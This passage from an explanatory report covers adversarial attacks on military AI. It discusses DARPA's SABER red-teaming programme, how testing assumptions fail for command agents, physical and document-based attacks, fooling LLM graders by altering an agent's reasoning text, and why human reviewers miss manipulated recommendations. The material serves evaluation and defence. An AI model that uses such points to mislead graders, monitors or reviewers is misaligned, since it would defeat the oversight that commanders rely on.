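DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025, but the first contracts came later. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems dated 1 February 2026, and GovContractFinder's listing of the same title (2026) includes another of $4.7 million with the same date. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

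The plan allows four months for preparation and nine for each exercise. Counting from February 2026, the ground exercise would run until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late that year. No results appear to be public yet, and many may never be, because participants need secret clearances and DARPA must approve any publication.

Bastian said in a March 2025 presentation that adversarial attacks on AI had "not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and the DARPA programme page still carried the same statement in January 2026. The best-known field cases do not clearly contradict it. Jamming and spoofing in Ukraine defeat radio receivers, not learned models, and nobody has published a test of the tyres placed on Russian bombers. Secret tests or unreported attacks could already have made the statement out of date.

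### What tests of an agent can still show

SABER tests vehicles whose task stays fairly fixed. Agents for command and control are harder to test because they choose their own sources, remember earlier work and pass tasks to other agents. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues reviewed 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices, each of which holds less well for agents.

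| What testers usually assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test samples | It combines actions in ways nobody listed |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to query |
| The connected systems and tools stay the same | It can gain tools and helper agents after certification |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | Early differences carry forward, and memory changes later runs |
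| Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without a software update |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | One agent's output becomes another's input |
| An operator can understand it and step in | It may work too fast and change too much |

In one of their examples, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea from radar, aircraft, submarine sensors and allied reports. The agent decides where the picture has gaps and which sensors to query to fill them. If testers jam one radar to see how well the agent copes, it turns to other sources. The jamming therefore changes the agent's inputs as well as its results, and the testers can't easily tell which change caused an error.

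An enemy could exploit the same arrangement by making an area look fully observed, so that the agent sends no sensor there. To catch this, testers need their own record of where the ships were and a log of every source the agent consulted.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system is safe. They propose ten narrower claims that tests might support once the methods mature. Three concern what an agent may do:

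- It works within a stated mission and set of conditions.
- Testers can recognise a bad sequence of actions even when the final answer looks acceptable.
- Software checks high-consequence actions against explicit rules before they take effect.

Three of the seven concern change over time: testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation, trace its cause, and correct it everywhere it has spread before it affects the mission. The other four concern teams of agents: testers can measure what combining the agents changes, observe the messages between them, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the team.

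Ordinary variation between test runs can hide an attack. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the difference between repeated runs. Tests could therefore miss a planted document that makes a team of agents slightly worse. In one study they cite where a language model graded an agent's work, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who can influence the agent's text might therefore also distort the test results.

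Testing every combination of attacks soon becomes impractical. The five-drone system can be attacked through the scene, signals, messages, documents and training data. With each of these five attacks either on or off, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, before testers vary the weather, the mission or the attacker's knowledge. Six well-chosen tests can cover all the on/off settings of every pair of attacks, but any three attacks have eight settings between them, so six tests must miss at least two. This shortcut usually relies on the premise that most failures need only a few factors, which Richard and colleagues point out nobody has validated for teams of agents. An attacker who combines attacks is also deliberately looking for the exceptions, the failures that need more factors.

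Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it in service. An army could keep a frozen copy of the certified agent, give it a sample of the live inputs that the agent in service receives, and compare their answers. A growing difference would show that the agent in service had changed, and could trigger a new test. But if an enemy is feeding both the same false data, they may agree on the wrong answer.

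The review infers most of these problems from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, and reports no agent tests of its own. Classified programmes may have solved problems that remain open in public documents.

### The dispute over the size of the threat

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, mainly because of practical obstacles. An enemy cannot control the height or angle of a drone's camera, and by their estimate a patch meant to work from far away might have to be the size of a football field. They also calculated that if an attack succeeded in 99% of video frames, a detector running at 30 frames per second would still find a vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If they are correlated, the gaps between detections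 could be longer.

Cruder methods often did as well as adversarial attacks, or better, in these tests. A speaker-recognition program identified voices in Mandarin recordings 82% of the time. An adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, but the results support the view that an enemy would try simple methods first.

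Defenders can also adapt by retraining their detectors. Zhang and colleagues simulated a radar reflector at the centre of each vehicle, which cut a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors raised its average precision to 56%. This defence works only if the defender notices the attack, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that hide something are hard to notice.

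One of their experiments suggests that hiding a model's details may not protect it much. They reduced a small image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8% with full knowledge of the model, and to 18% without access to its design or training data. The attack changed pixels digitally, so it did not have to work when printed or viewed from a distance.

The opposing case starts from the limited testing so far. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA draws a different lesson from this than RAND does. Laboratory results may exaggerate the danger of a single attack, but they also leave out attacks that combine several methods. RAND's study covered sensing but not planners, and it did not examine decoys or attacks delivered through a computer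 network.

Imani and Lan add that an intelligent enemy would watch how a system responds and change its methods. The best evidence for this comes from language models. An automated attacker rarely misled Claude Opus 5 at first but usually did after further training, although this was on scenarios the attacker had practised.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different systems. The obstacles RAND describes are serious for someone trying to hide a moving truck from a high-flying drone, but they hardly apply to a forged document, which is very easy to copy and whose effect doesn't depend on viewing distance. RAND's point about crude methods should also worry defenders, because it means a realistic test has to include tarpaulins as well as elaborate patterns.

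### Official test requirements

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that such weapons work against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. But the directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to a planner that only drafts options for a commander.

When Bastian presented SABER in March 2025, the US military already tested cybersecurity in six phases, which begin with understanding the requirements and end with an assessment in which testers act as the enemy. Bastian said that no equivalent existed for AI security. There were no detailed procedures for attacking the AI itself, the military had no suitable testing ground, and no organisation had proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. SABER's partners include the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which could turn the programme's methods into routine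 practice.

Public promises, such as the promise to test Agent Network rigorously, are broader than these procedures. Richard and colleagues argue that such a promise needs specific claims, evidence for each claim, and a reason to believe that the test conditions match those in the field. For instance, checking that incoming documents have the right format would satisfy a procedure without showing that the planner ignores orders hidden in the documents.

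### Whether a human reviewer catches the error

The other common promise is that a person will approve important decisions. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well this works, because that requires experiments on people, but they summarise earlier research on supervising automation. More automation generally improves routine performance and often reduces workload, but it also leaves operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when the automation fails. Explanations don't reliably help, and can make people trust a system more than they should.

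A manipulated recommendation is harder to catch than an ordinary fault because the enemy designed it to look reasonable. In the valley, the officer would see a forged folder, matching holes and a clear explanation of why the northern road is safer. If a new watch has just taken over, the officer may also inherit the planner's earlier conclusions without knowing which came from observation and which from inference.

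A shortage of time makes manipulated recommendations harder to catch. Suppose an AI planner produces 60 recommendations an hour, and properly checking one against the original video and documents takes five minutes. One officer can check only 12 of them, so if the officer picks at random, a single manipulated recommendation has an 80% chance of going unchecked. Checking the most consequential recommendations first would help, unless the enemy can make a dangerous one look routine.

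Armies could directly measure how often officers catch manipulated recommendations by planting some among sound ones during exercises. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of this. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 recommendations are manipulated, and that officers reject 30% of these and 5% of the sound ones. They approve about 95% of all recommendations, which looks like healthy trust in a good system, but they also approve three or four of the five manipulated ones. They reject about 50 sound ones, so commanders may start pressing their staff to object less.
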